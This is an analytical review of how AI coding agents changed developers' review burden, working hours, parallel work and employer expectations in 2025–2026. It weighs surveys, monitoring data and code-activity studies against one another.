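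Automated checks can also make the remaining human review harder to do well. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewing agent finds 8, which the coding agent then fixes. A person who reads all 100 changes now comes across one fault in every 50 instead of one in every 10. Long stretches without a fault make it harder to pay attention, as in Bainbridge's control rooms. Reading only the 20 riskiest changes would save most of the reviewing time, but the two remaining faults might be among the other 80.

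Tests written by an agent may repeat its mistakes. If an agent wrongly assumes that a shop applies discounts after tax, it may write both the code and the tests that way, and every test will pass, so someone still has to know what the shop wanted. The account of people as monitors therefore fits the approval of agents' actions fairly well, but today's code review only partly. It could fit code review better as agents' own checks improve.

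### Who does the extra checking

The developer who gave the agent the task seems to do most of the initial checking. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents compared the output with the requirements and 56% looked through the changes, while only 21% relied on another developer. In Dasanayake and colleagues' survey, 73% thought developers should be accountable for AI-generated code.

Colleagues take on another part of the work when the code reaches review. The developer who submits it can save time by checking less, but the reviewer then has to find the faults, explain them and read the corrected version. A team could make this extra work visible by counting review as part of each developer's workload, as Wu and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a developer who opens 20 pull requests may look more productive than the colleague who spent the week reviewing them.

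Wu and colleagues report that 69% of developers thought line-by-line review could not keep pace with generated code. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to do so. This saves time at first, but anyone who later changes the code will have to work out what it does. That may be a growing problem, since 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

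Engineers may also have to check code from colleagues in other departments, who can now write their own with AI.

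## Wider tasks, parallel work and longer days among AI users, 2025–2026

At a technology company in the United States, product managers and designers began writing code with AI in 2025. Engineers then spent time coaching them and finishing their incomplete pull requests. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, reported this in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026).

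The company had about 200 workers and paid for AI tool subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, the researchers observed people at work two days a week, followed internal communication channels and conducted more than 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for Berkeley that the researchers had started the study without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work or adds to it.

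### Wider jobs, fewer pauses and several tasks at once

People took on a wider range of tasks because AI could fill gaps in their knowledge. Researchers took on engineering tasks, and people across the company attempted work they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. Ranganathan and Ye think staff did some work that might otherwise have justified hiring someone. Much of the engineers' extra work came through Slack messages or quick questions at someone's desk, so it would not have shown up in a count of formal code reviews.

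People also worked during their breaks. They prompted AI at lunch, in meetings or while waiting for a file to load, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, which made it easy to continue in the evening. Some people realized only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. The claims staff in Turner's study also lost their pauses when they got a faster system, but they had a queue of clients to deal with, while these employees filled the pauses themselves.

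Third, people kept several tasks going at once. An engineer might write code by hand while AI generated another version, or run several agents in parallel. People also revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could handle them in the background. They felt they had a "partner", but they also kept switching their attention, checking output and accumulating unfinished tasks.

### How extra work became normal

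No one had to demand these changes. In Ranganathan and Ye's account, AI sped up some tasks, and people came to expect that speed. To keep up, workers relied on AI more, which led them to attempt a wider range of work and made their days denser. Ye told Counts that work that was once extra effort could become "standard performance".

Suppose ten people each finish ten tasks a week, and three of them start doing 14 because they enjoy the new tool. The average rises to 11.2. The other seven work as before but are now below average, and a manager who never raised a target may start to question their performance. If they speed up too, the first three no longer stand out. This resembles the autonomy paradox that Mazmanian and colleagues found with mobile email, except that people form expectations from their colleagues' output instead of their reply times.

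The study's main strength is that the researchers watched people work and could see habits that a survey would probably miss. The company didn't require employees to use AI, so a mandate can't explain what happened. But managers may have favoured people who did more, and the article has no information on how the company set pay or promotions.

The article is much weaker evidence of how common or large the changes were. It doesn't report how many people took on wider jobs or worked through lunch, or how many hours anyone worked. A company of 200 people can become busier over eight months for many reasons, such as a big customer or a late product, and the researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison. An observer at the office also can't see what people do at home, so the evidence on evening work must come mostly from interviews and messages. The claim that AI "consistently"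 intensified work is therefore too strong.

Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day", which could mean that they spread the same amount of work over a longer day. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* turned this into the stronger claim that they "worked more hours". One engineer did say, "You just work the same amount or even more", but that is one person's impression.

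Ranganathan and Ye described their research as still in progress, and neither a full paper nor a replication seems to have appeared since. The closest check is the Danish survey from late 2024, which found that fewer than a fifth of chatbot users had taken on new kinds of tasks, even where employers promoted the tools. Those users had weaker tools, so the share may be higher now, but the company Ranganathan and Ye studied still looks like an unusually enthusiastic workplace.

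### Running several agents in parallel

Parallel work can remove the pauses from a day without making it longer. Suppose a task needs 30 minutes of a developer's attention, for writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for an hour in between. A developer who handles one task at a time spends 60 of every 90 minutes waiting. A developer running three agents spends those 60 minutes on the other two tasks.

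| In a six-hour day | One agent | Three agents | Three agents, 10 minutes lost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Hours of attention | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours of waiting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If a task needs *a* minutes of attention and the agent runs for *w* minutes, a developer has to run (a + w)/a tasks at once to fill every minute. Here that is 90/30, or three. This number rises when agents can work longer without help and falls when they work faster.

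The last column includes the time a developer needs to remember where each task stood. The developer then spends a quarter of the day remembering, but still finishes more than twice as many tasks as with one agent. A company that measures only output would therefore have good reason to encourage parallel work, even if people find it exhausting.

In a blog post about the Berkeley study, software developer Willison (2026) says he often works on two or three projects in parallel. He gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day feels almost gone. If his experience is typical, few people could work this way for eight hours, which may limit how much parallel work they do. They might fill the rest of the day with easier work, or carry on and check the output less carefully.

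Parallel work also makes time harder to measure. If a developer runs three 90-minute tasks at the same time, adding up the task times gives four and a half hours for an hour and a half of work. The accounting identity holds only if making time and checking time mean the developer's own attention. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who use several agents at once, which is a serious problem for its trials if more developers start working this way.

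### The proposed "AI practice"

Ranganathan and Ye doubt that people can simply regulate themselves. They propose that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of shared norms for how to use AI, when to stop and how far work should expand. They suggest short pauses before major decisions, in which a team must state one counterargument and one link to the organisation's goals. They also recommend saving non-urgent notifications for natural breaks and protecting periods of concentrated work. Because AI lets people do more work alone, they want companies to set aside time for employees to talk to each other.

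Nobody appears to have tested the programme. Holding back notifications has the most support from older research. Interruptions raised stress in the experiment by Mark and colleagues, and the engineers Perlow studied thought quiet time helped. But quiet time faded because the company still rewarded the old habits. An AI practice could fail the same way if people who ignored it got more done and were promoted.

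The suggestions also address some problems better than others. Batching notifications could make parallel work less hectic. Pausing to consider a counterargument may improve a decision, but it doesn't stop people from working through lunch. None of the three limits how many extra tasks people take on, which is where the cycle starts. Counting engineers' help to other departments as part of their workload, as with code review, would address this more directly.

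A company could test part of the programme quite cheaply by randomly assigning half of its teams to receive messages from agents only at set times, then comparing the two groups' hours, evening activity, finished work and fatigue after several months. The teams would have to be fairly independent, since people waiting for an answer from another team could otherwise undermine the rule.

### Longer workdays in monitoring data

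ActivTrak, which sells software that records what employees do on their computers, analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. It reported on this group, which was much larger than the Berkeley study's, in a late-October press release, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026).

The average workday spanned 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for groups that did, according to *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026). ActivTrak defined heavy users as people who spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI in at least five sessions. Light users spent less than ten minutes a day, and regular users fell in between.

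The span of a workday includes breaks, so it can grow even if working time doesn't. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, missed this distinction and wrote that AI users worked up to 90 minutes more each day.

The 90 minutes may not apply to the heaviest users. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that heavy users spent 32.3% of their workday outside scheduled hours, compared with 31.9% for non-users, a difference of 18 minutes. Non-users worked 7.6 hours a day, so their share was about 145 minutes. Adding 18 gives 163 minutes for heavy users, and if that was 32.3% of their day, they worked about 8.4 hours. Their day would then be only about 50 minutes longer than that of non-users, the smallest gap for any group of AI users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using more AI makes the day longer.

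These figures also imply that even non-users spent more than two hours a day outside their scheduled hours. That seems high, and the schedules in the software may often not match people's real ones.

Selection is an even bigger problem. People with heavy workloads have more reason to try a tool that might help, and the Korean survey found that workers with longer hours were more likely to use AI. ActivTrak also defines heavy users partly by minutes of AI use per day, so longer days can turn people into heavy users even if AI has no effect on their hours. Someone who spends 9% of her time on AI reaches 43 minutes in an eight-hour day and counts as a regular user. In a nine-hour day she reaches 49 minutes and, with enough sessions, counts as a heavy user.

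ActivTrak's other reports show how much the answer depends on definitions:

| Published | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Length of workday, AI users and others | 8 minutes longer |
| Mid-2026 | Productive time, AI users and non-users | 17 minutes longer |
| Mid-2026 | Workday span, deepest AI users and the next level down | 19 minutes shorter |
| October 2026 | Workday span, groups of AI users and non-users | 48 to 90 minutes longer |

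The figure in the first row comes from ActivTrak (2025), and the two from mid-2026 come from *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), an analysis of 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations. The deepest users had a span of 6 hours 46 minutes, which Altemus took as a sign that AI saves time without causing overwork. But one condition for being in this group was spending more than 10% of working time in AI tools, and that share takes fewer minutes to reach in a short day. Using AI for 45 minutes takes up 11% of a day lasting 6 hours 46 minutes but only 9% of one lasting 8 hours 20 minutes. The definition could therefore make deep users' days look short, just as a threshold in minutes can make heavy users' days look long.

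In *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak compared the same 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time in every measured kind of application rose by between 27% and 346%, and time on email doubled. These increases are implausibly large for people who were already working full days. Even the smallest would stretch an eight-hour day spent entirely in these applications to more than ten hours. The software may have recorded only part of people's work in the earlier period, for instance because some had just joined the company.

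The same report found that the average workday across all 163,638 employees shortened by 2% between 2023 and 2025, while the share who used AI rose to 80%. But weekend work increased, which an average workday can hide. People who worked on Saturdays averaged 4 hours 37 minutes, an increase of 46%.

Another reason for caution is that ActivTrak sells tools for measuring how AI affects employees. It can use either result to promote them, since managers may want to monitor longer days or show that AI has shortened them. Its data also come only from companies that chose to monitor their staff, and people who know that software records their activity may behave differently from other office workers. Outsiders can't check the analysis because the data are proprietary.

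The October figures on attention are more interesting for developers, though they come from the same source. Heavy users' uninterrupted sessions lasted 38 minutes on average, compared with 48 for light users. According to Sugue, software engineers switched applications 0.6 times an hour, while people who used AI in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. But a low count is poor evidence that engineers can concentrate, because an engineer who supervises four agents in one coding program may turn from one problem to another every few minutes without switching applications.

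A survey commissioned by Zoom suggests that people take some of the saved time for themselves. Royle (2026) reports that 76% of the AI users surveyed said they saved at least half an hour a day, and that most stepped away from their desks instead of taking on more tasks. Zoom sells AI tools, so it benefits from this picture. But the result doesn't contradict ActivTrak's, because someone who goes to the gym in the afternoon and finishes work later has both more free time during the day and a longer span between starting and finishing work.

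### Code changes in the evening and at weekends

Records of code changes allow a better comparison for developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. For the 564 who were active in at least three months, it compared each developer's activity before and after adopting AI. Comparing developers with themselves matters because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools.

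| Average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21.2 | 43.4 |
| Days with activity a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Weekend days with activity a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Hours between first and last activity in a day | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Weekend activity doubled but remained rare, rising from about one day every three and a half months to one every seven weeks. Most of the extra output came from people doing more on days when they already worked. He and colleagues estimate that additional days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

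The longer daily span is weak evidence of longer hours, because developers who do more leave more traces. If someone leaves *n* traces at random moments in an eight-hour day, the average time between the first and the last is

8 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) hours

This is 4.8 hours with four traces and 5.7 with six. Two more traces a day would therefore produce about the same increase as in the table, even if nobody arrived earlier or left later. The check is rough because real activity comes in bursts, but it shows that extra output can easily be mistaken for longer working hours.

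The increase in the share of activity outside usual hours is harder to dismiss, because more output on the same schedule would leave that share unchanged. He and colleagues counted an event as off-hours if it was more than five hours from a reference hour based on the developer's weekdays in 2024. For a reference hour of 1 p.m., that means before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m. The increase remained when the researchers excluded commits, which an agent can make while its user is away, and counted only pull requests and reviews.

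AI may not be the only cause, because the company had also set a target of doubling output. When He and colleagues compared adopters with coworkers in the same month, who faced the same target, adoption still raised the off-hours share by about two percentage points, but it lengthened the daily span by only 20 minutes instead of almost 40. The target may also have led some people to start using AI and work harder in the same month, and this method can't separate the target's effect from AI's.

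Other datasets show smaller or less certain changes. Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 500 developers as their employers introduced AI. According to Scientific American, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside normal hours. If their total commits grew as fast as their pull requests, the share made out of hours fell slightly, for example from 20% to about 19%.

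*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that about 37.2% of commits with AI-generated code were made outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of commits written by people alone. It found no consistent difference at weekends. The gap of 1.4 percentage points is very small, and it could arise if people who already worked in the evening were slightly more likely to use AI.

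Surveys of developers suggest a bigger change. In LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026), 45% of respondents said they worked more hours a week than a year earlier, up from 38% in 2025. But people often misremember their past workload, as Green warned, and many already reported longer hours in 2025, when agents were less capable. The code records are better evidence, and they point to a modest increase in evening and weekend work at one company with a demanding target, rather than a much longer week for developers in general.

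### Long weeks at AI laboratories

The longest reported hours are at the companies that build the tools. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026) summarises BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. People at Meta described late nights, weekend work and feeling always on call.

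These employees have some of the best AI tools available, but their long hours could also come from their companies' race to release better models. An engineer who goes in on a Sunday to check that nothing has broken before a launch would probably have done so without a coding agent. A former OpenAI employee also described "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs, and either could keep people at work longer.

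That person had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025 and now works 50 to 60 at another AI startup, except during intense periods before releases. AI tools improved over that time, so the drop suggests that the employer mattered more than the tools. This is only one person's account, though, and people who have left an employer may remember it less favorably than those who stayed.

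According to Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, AI created extra work there in a different way. He said the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that other internal systems then failed more often and engineers had to fix them at night. Survey data only on whether those engineers used AI would not reveal this cause.

The interviews are good evidence that some people at these companies work extremely long hours, but not of how many do. They are poor evidence about ordinary software teams that use the same agents but aren't racing to release a new model.

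### What brings people back to an agent

Many developers seem to find it hard to ignore a coding agent at night, though it should be easier than ignoring a client who is waiting for a reply. In the example of Ana and Ben, both answered emails at night because the slower one would lose reputation. A developer who goes to bed when an agent has finished its task or needs permission to continue has no such loss, unless a colleague or manager can see what the agent produced overnight.

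One practical reason is that an agent waiting for an answer gets nothing done. Suppose a developer starts a task at six in the evening, and at seven the agent stops to ask a question. If she checks at nine and answers in five minutes, the agent can work for another eleven hours before she returns at eight in the morning. Otherwise, it sits idle all night. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar imbalance in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, saying that he could no longer come up with ideas fast enough.

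However, the benefit may be smaller than it seems. If the developer already has more code than she can review, a night's output only makes the queue longer. Checking the agent at nine helps only if she will have time to deal with the results or the agent can test them well enough itself.

People may also keep checking their agents because they can't predict what they will find. LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) compares agents to slot machines, because each prompt quickly brings a result that may be brilliant or useless. This is an analogy, not a finding, but it can be tested. If uncertainty draws people back, they should check less often as agents become more reliable, whereas they should check more often if they return because agents are useful.

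Building things with an agent can also be fun, and there is always another feature to add. Willison knew people who were losing sleep because they could not resist "just one more prompt". The programmer Steve Yegge told LeadDev that AI can "woo you into staying at your computer longer than you should". He also regretted helping set unrealistic standards for the industry.

In a survey by Coddy, a company that teaches coding, 43% of developers said they had kept coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop. The figure was 62% for users of OpenAI's Codex and 40% for users of Claude Code. Both are coding agents, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps the kind of people who choose each one. The survey didn't establish how often developers had stayed up late fixing bugs before they had AI.

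Ye told Counts that people spoke of momentum when they described working with AI from moment to moment, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Developers who say in a survey that they like their agent could therefore still be wearing themselves out.

Other people's expectations may matter too, even if the agent has none. Lauren Peate, the chief executive of Multitudes, told Scientific American that developers the company interviewed felt added pressure to get more done, and that this seemed to contribute to their longer hours. If a team leader checks each morning what everyone's agents finished overnight, a developer who left hers idle is again in the same position as Ana.

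The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer who works late for pleasure on a private project could turn off notifications on her own, but one who works late to keep up with her team would fall behind if she turned them off, unless her teammates did the same.

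## Whether employers expect more from developers who use AI, 2025–2026

Developers who feel they have to keep up with their team's agents may be right that their employers now expect more from them. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues argue in *At What Cost?* (2026) that performance standards often rise when technology makes people more efficient. They base this on research outside software and have no data of their own, so the claim still needs testing on developers.

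The best test would compare what a company required before and after it adopted AI, but most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys. These often don't distinguish between raising the output target, keeping the target but cutting the team, and requiring people to use AI regardless of their output. Developers may also conclude that their employer wants more when nobody has said so.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

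The company that He and colleagues studied set an unusually explicit target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

The email itself seems to have had little effect. Excluding the effect of AI adoption, pull requests per developer rose by about 10% after the email, and a second version of the model showed no increase. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. The company reached its target only in April 2026. If the email had simply made people work harder, output should have jumped in the summer of 2025, including among developers who didn't use AI.

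The required output therefore doubled, but effort probably rose much less, since extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The standard for human review fell as automated review took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment dropped from about 39% to 21%.

The company set the same target for all developers, though AI helped some more than others. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If managers held each developer to the company's target, those who maintained old code would have had to achieve most of the increase in other ways, perhaps by working longer or choosing easier tasks.

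The study's data end in the month the company reached its target, so they can't show whether it then set a higher one.

### Higher goals and smaller teams at Amazon

*At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025), a blog post that reproduces New York Times reporting, cites three Amazon engineers who said the company had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Using AI was officially optional, but they felt they had little choice if they wanted to meet goals that affected their performance reviews.

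One engineer said his team often had to build a website feature in a few days instead of the few weeks it used to have. The team did this by using AI and holding fewer meetings to collect feedback and discuss alternatives, so some of the time saved came from skipping work that might have improved the feature. A second engineer said AI had made her only modestly more efficient.

Staffing also changed. One engineer's team had shrunk to about half its size in a year but still had to produce roughly the same amount of code, so each remaining person had to produce about twice as much even though the team's target had not risen. Suppose two developers each work 40 hours a week and AI cuts the time per task by 30%. Their combined work now takes 56 hours instead of 80. If one of them leaves, the other has 16 hours more work than before. AI would have to halve the time per task to keep that person's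 week at 40 hours.

Amazon replied that it regularly reviews whether teams have enough staff and may add more if necessary. It also said it would keep adapting how it uses generative AI. The quoted reply doesn't address the output goals.

Amazon employees told the Guardian that the company pressed them to use AI in all their work and tracked how much they used it, and that this made them less productive. A spokesperson answered that Amazon has hundreds of thousands of corporate employees, who use AI in different ways to learn what works best for them. That is a fair reason not to generalise from a few interviews, but it doesn't contradict what those employees said about their own teams.

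The labour economist Lawrence Katz told The New York Times that preliminary research pointed to "a speedup for knowledge workers". Complicated projects used to take a month or two, and nobody could monitor them closely, so developers had a lot of slack. Shorter tasks leave less of it. A developer with three days to finish can't spend an afternoon thinking as easily as one with a month, even if both deadlines are realistic.

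Adopting AI does not yet seem to shrink most teams. LeadDev surveyed 600 people, mostly engineering managers and senior engineers, for its *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026). Of these, 8% said AI had reduced their headcount in 2025, and 21% expected it to do so in 2026. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI tools, though their estimate does not rule out sizeable cuts.

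### AI use in performance reviews

Some companies have set standards for using AI rather than for output. Shopify's chief executive told employees in April 2025 that using AI was "now a baseline expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. According to He and colleagues, Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

A requirement to use AI changes nothing for a developer who already uses an agent for most tasks. It can make work harder when the agent is poor at a task, because the developer may have to use it anyway, correct the result and still finish on time.

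Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, interviewed Tim Seamans, vice president of AI acceleration at the cybersecurity company Mimecast. Managers there consider AI in performance reviews, and about half of employees have set themselves goals such as learning to build a team of AI agents. Software also sends managers regular reports on each person's AI use.

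Mimecast gives employees no credit in reviews for the time they save, though someone who saves five hours and spends them on another valuable project may benefit. The company ties bonuses partly to company-level results, and Seamans said these targets don't require AI but are "almost unachievable" unless people rethink how they work with it. Employees who don't do this would tend towards an "under-delivering" rating. In effect, the performance standard is set for people who use AI.

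These are Mimecast's own statements about its policy, so they are good evidence of what it wants from employees, but not of how many employees received a lower rating or worked longer. Seamans also said that simply introducing AI brings an improvement of 10% to 15%, and that companies must reorganise the work to get ten times the return. An employee who has achieved only the first improvement would find it very hard to meet a target based on the second.

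### How many developers report higher expectations

Survey results vary widely, largely because the questions differ. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software consultancy Adaptavist. The largest figure comes from a question that combines higher expectations with fewer resources.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, instead asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries to describe difficulties with AI in their own words. They then counted how many people brought up each theme.

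| Source | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LeadDev | Higher productivity expectations are AI's main effect on their approach to engineering talent | 18% |
| Sugue | Employers ask them to do more with fewer resources because of AI expectations | 60% |
| Sugue | Employers judge them on how much they use AI rather than on quality | 47% |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Faster technical work, with higher expectations or less chance to learn | 23% |
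| de Souza Santos and colleagues | New pressures and expectations from organisations, as a career concern | 21% |

The LeadDev figure probably underestimates how many employers expect more, because respondents could choose only one main effect. Almost half chose training their existing engineers to work with AI, and some of those respondents may have raised expectations too. The 60% figure is probably too high, because a developer whose team had lost people could agree even if the team's target had stayed the same.

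Three themes in the technostress study mentioned expectations. Two are in the table, and the third covers ten people who described changes in workplace expectations, responsibilities or interactions. Because the same person could appear in all three, the total is between 28 and 63 people, or 23% to 52%. Even the lower figure may include some who complained only about having less time to learn. The questions invited complaints, which could raise the count, but respondents had to bring up higher expectations themselves, which could lower it. Thirteen respondents reported no difficult experience with AI.

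Higher expectations therefore seem common, but it is hard to say whether a quarter or more than half of developers face them. None of these surveys compared the same developers' targets before and after their employers adopted AI.

The comments in the technostress study also describe different kinds of expectation. One person's managers assigned more work because they thought that person could finish everything faster. Another felt "pressured to output more because of AI", but that pressure may have come from a manager, colleagues or news about AI. Pressure that workers only infer can still change their behaviour, as it did among Roy's machine operators, but it isn't evidence that an employer raised a standard.

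Companies that sell software make similar inferences about managers. The survey for Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) covered 3,500 developers and managers. In *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, the company suggests that leaders are probably "banking time savings" from AI without fixing other problems that slow developers down. That explanation is plausible, but Atlassian inferred it from its survey rather than measuring what those leaders did.

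Workloads can also grow when expectations stay the same. In a survey by Harness, which sells software delivery tools, 81% of developers said they spent more time reviewing code, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*.

### Job demands and burnout

In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) examined whether this kind of pressure is linked to burnout. They recruited participants through 56 open-source communities and professional groups and used 442 of the 688 responses.

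Their model is a relative of Karasek's. Job demands combine workload with pressure from the organisation to use AI, and job resources combine autonomy with time and training to learn AI. A separate question asked how positive people felt about AI. Feng and colleagues then estimated how strongly each was linked to burnout while holding the others constant:

| Factor | Change in burnout when the factor is one standard deviation higher |
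|---|---|
| Job demands | +0.40 standard deviations |
| Job resources | −0.36 standard deviations |
| Favourable view of AI | −0.25 standard deviations |

A developer with demands one standard deviation above average would therefore have a predicted burnout score 0.40 standard deviations above average. If her resources were equally far above average, most of that difference would disappear. Autonomy contributed more to this reduction than training did. The model adds the effects of demands and resources, so it can't test whether autonomy weakens the effect of demands on burnout.

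Feng and colleagues write that adopting AI increases burnout by raising job demands, but their model can't establish this because it estimates the path from demands to burnout but not the path from AI adoption to demands. Workload also mattered more than pressure to use AI, and the workload questions were general. For example, a developer asked whether they had to do more than they could do well could say yes because of AI, a late project or a colleague's resignation.

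The questions about demands and burnout also overlap. One of the four burnout items asked whether people's workload was manageable, so anyone with too much work would tend to score high on both. This probably makes the link look stronger than it is. And because everyone answered only once, the results can't rule out that exhausted people judged an ordinary workload more harshly.

People at larger organisations reported more pressure to use AI and less autonomy, but their workload was no heavier. This suggests that pressure to use AI doesn't necessarily mean more work. Experience and having a coding role weren't linked to workload either. Large employers may have been quicker to announce AI policies than to increase workloads, although the survey can't show what happened later.

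*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) apparently used the same survey. Among frequent AI users, 68.6% called their workload manageable, compared with 55.3% of less frequent users. If AI use usually led employers to overload developers, we would expect the opposite. But developers who found AI useful may have chosen to use it more, and those with impossible deadlines may have had no time to learn it.

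Frequent users were about as likely to feel exhausted, at 65.2% against 62.8%. A developer can have a manageable workload and still find the day exhausting, for instance if they finish everything on time but spend the day checking unfamiliar code. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, but together they show why surveys need to ask about workload and exhaustion separately.

### Rising targets without a ratchet

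Higher targets after a company adopts AI don't prove a ratchet effect, because managers may have raised them in expectation of higher output rather than in response to it. At the company with the doubling goal, the target came before most of the gains. Amazon's chief executive had also predicted that AI would "change the norms" for coding. A developer who holds back can't prevent an increase based on expectations, so she may miss the new target and can at most hope to influence the next one.

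A company-wide target also gives each person little reason to hold back, as did the group terms in Cardella and Depew's experiment. If one of 400 engineers sharing a target merges four extra pull requests in a month, the average rises by 0.01. Even if the company adds the whole increase to its next target, she will hardly notice. She would have more reason to hold back if her manager used her own count to set a personal goal.

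Many managers may not have the measurements to do that well. In the LeadDev survey, 63% of respondents said their organisations used employee feedback to judge AI's effect on productivity. Only 31% said they used development time per feature, and 22% said they used weekly time saved per developer. Managers who ask developers how much time they save depend on honest answers, whereas Roy's managers could count finished parts.

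Where companies do count code, developers can often raise the count without doing more useful work. Afroz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that trivial changes can inflate the number of commits, and that counting lines rewards long-winded code. Counting pull requests has a similar problem. Suppose two developers each add ten features. The first makes no mistakes and submits ten pull requests. The second introduces six bugs, fixes each in a separate pull request and submits 16 in total, which counts as 60% more productive.

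He and colleagues checked whether people had met the doubling target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that they had not. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. This is good evidence against splitting but weaker evidence against inflated output, because an agent can produce long changes as easily as short ones. Pull requests for bug fixes grew faster than those for new features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-generated code. They accept that their checks don't show how valuable the additional work was.

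Roy's operators could meet a higher target only by making more parts, so they had a strong reason to prevent an increase. Pull-request counts are easier to inflate. A developer might meet a higher target by submitting changes that nobody needed, so the increase would not make her own work much harder, though it might make her reviewers' work harder.

### Displaying AI use and hiding saved time

In the Adaptavist survey, 52% of developers said their employer's expectations led them to use AI more often than necessary. 58% said that AI use was becoming a formal performance measure, and 37% worried that they could lose their jobs if they didn't use it.

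Some employers measure AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies usually pay for. One respondent told LeadDev that their employer threatened to lay off people who did not use a particular coding tool, and ranked employees by how many tokens they used. The quickest way to move up such a ranking is to give an agent unnecessary work. De Souza Santos and colleagues mention that people already call this "tokenmaxxing".

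Developers who display their AI use are doing almost the opposite of what Roy's operators did, but they can still hide how quickly they finish their work. A developer can use plenty of tokens, finish a task on Tuesday and wait until Thursday to submit it. Her employer would see that she uses AI heavily but wouldn't know how long the task took.

People may also hide that they used AI because they fear looking less competent, which would not be a ratchet effect. The two motives should lead to different behaviour:

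| | Fear of a higher target | Fear of looking less competent |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer hides | How little time the task took | How much of the work AI did |
| Whom she hides it from | Mainly managers | Colleagues as well as managers |
| What could make her more open | A credible promise to keep the target unchanged | Seeing respected colleagues use AI openly |

A survey whose only question is whether people conceal their AI use can't show whether they do so to protect their spare time. A better study would compare when an agent finished its work with when the developer submitted it. Careful checking could explain some of the delay, so the study would also need records of testing and revision. If developers held finished work longer after their employer introduced individual targets, but didn't check it more, they would probably be protecting their spare time.

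### Layoffs and a weak hiring market

Employers might have demanded more from developers even without AI. In *Judgement > Output*, a blog post about engineering management, Cate (2026) argues that a comfortable industry became more cut-throat when near-zero interest rates ended, and that AI made this worse. When borrowing was cheap, a software company could more easily afford a large staff and slow projects. Cate also thinks companies now expect better judgment more than higher output, because AI has made it easy to produce code and documents that colleagues would rather not read.

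Stack Overflow's *AI vs Gen Z* (2025) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025. The peak came shortly before or around the release of ChatGPT, but also while American interest rates were rising rapidly, so we can't tell from the dates alone which caused the decline.

Layoffs are a less convincing explanation for the recent rise in working hours in LeadDev's surveys. The share of respondents whose companies had laid off staff in the previous year fell from 44% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 33% in 2026. The share who said they worked more hours than a year earlier rose from 35% to 38% and then 45%. If new layoffs were the main cause, the share working more hours should not have kept rising while layoffs fell and then levelled off.

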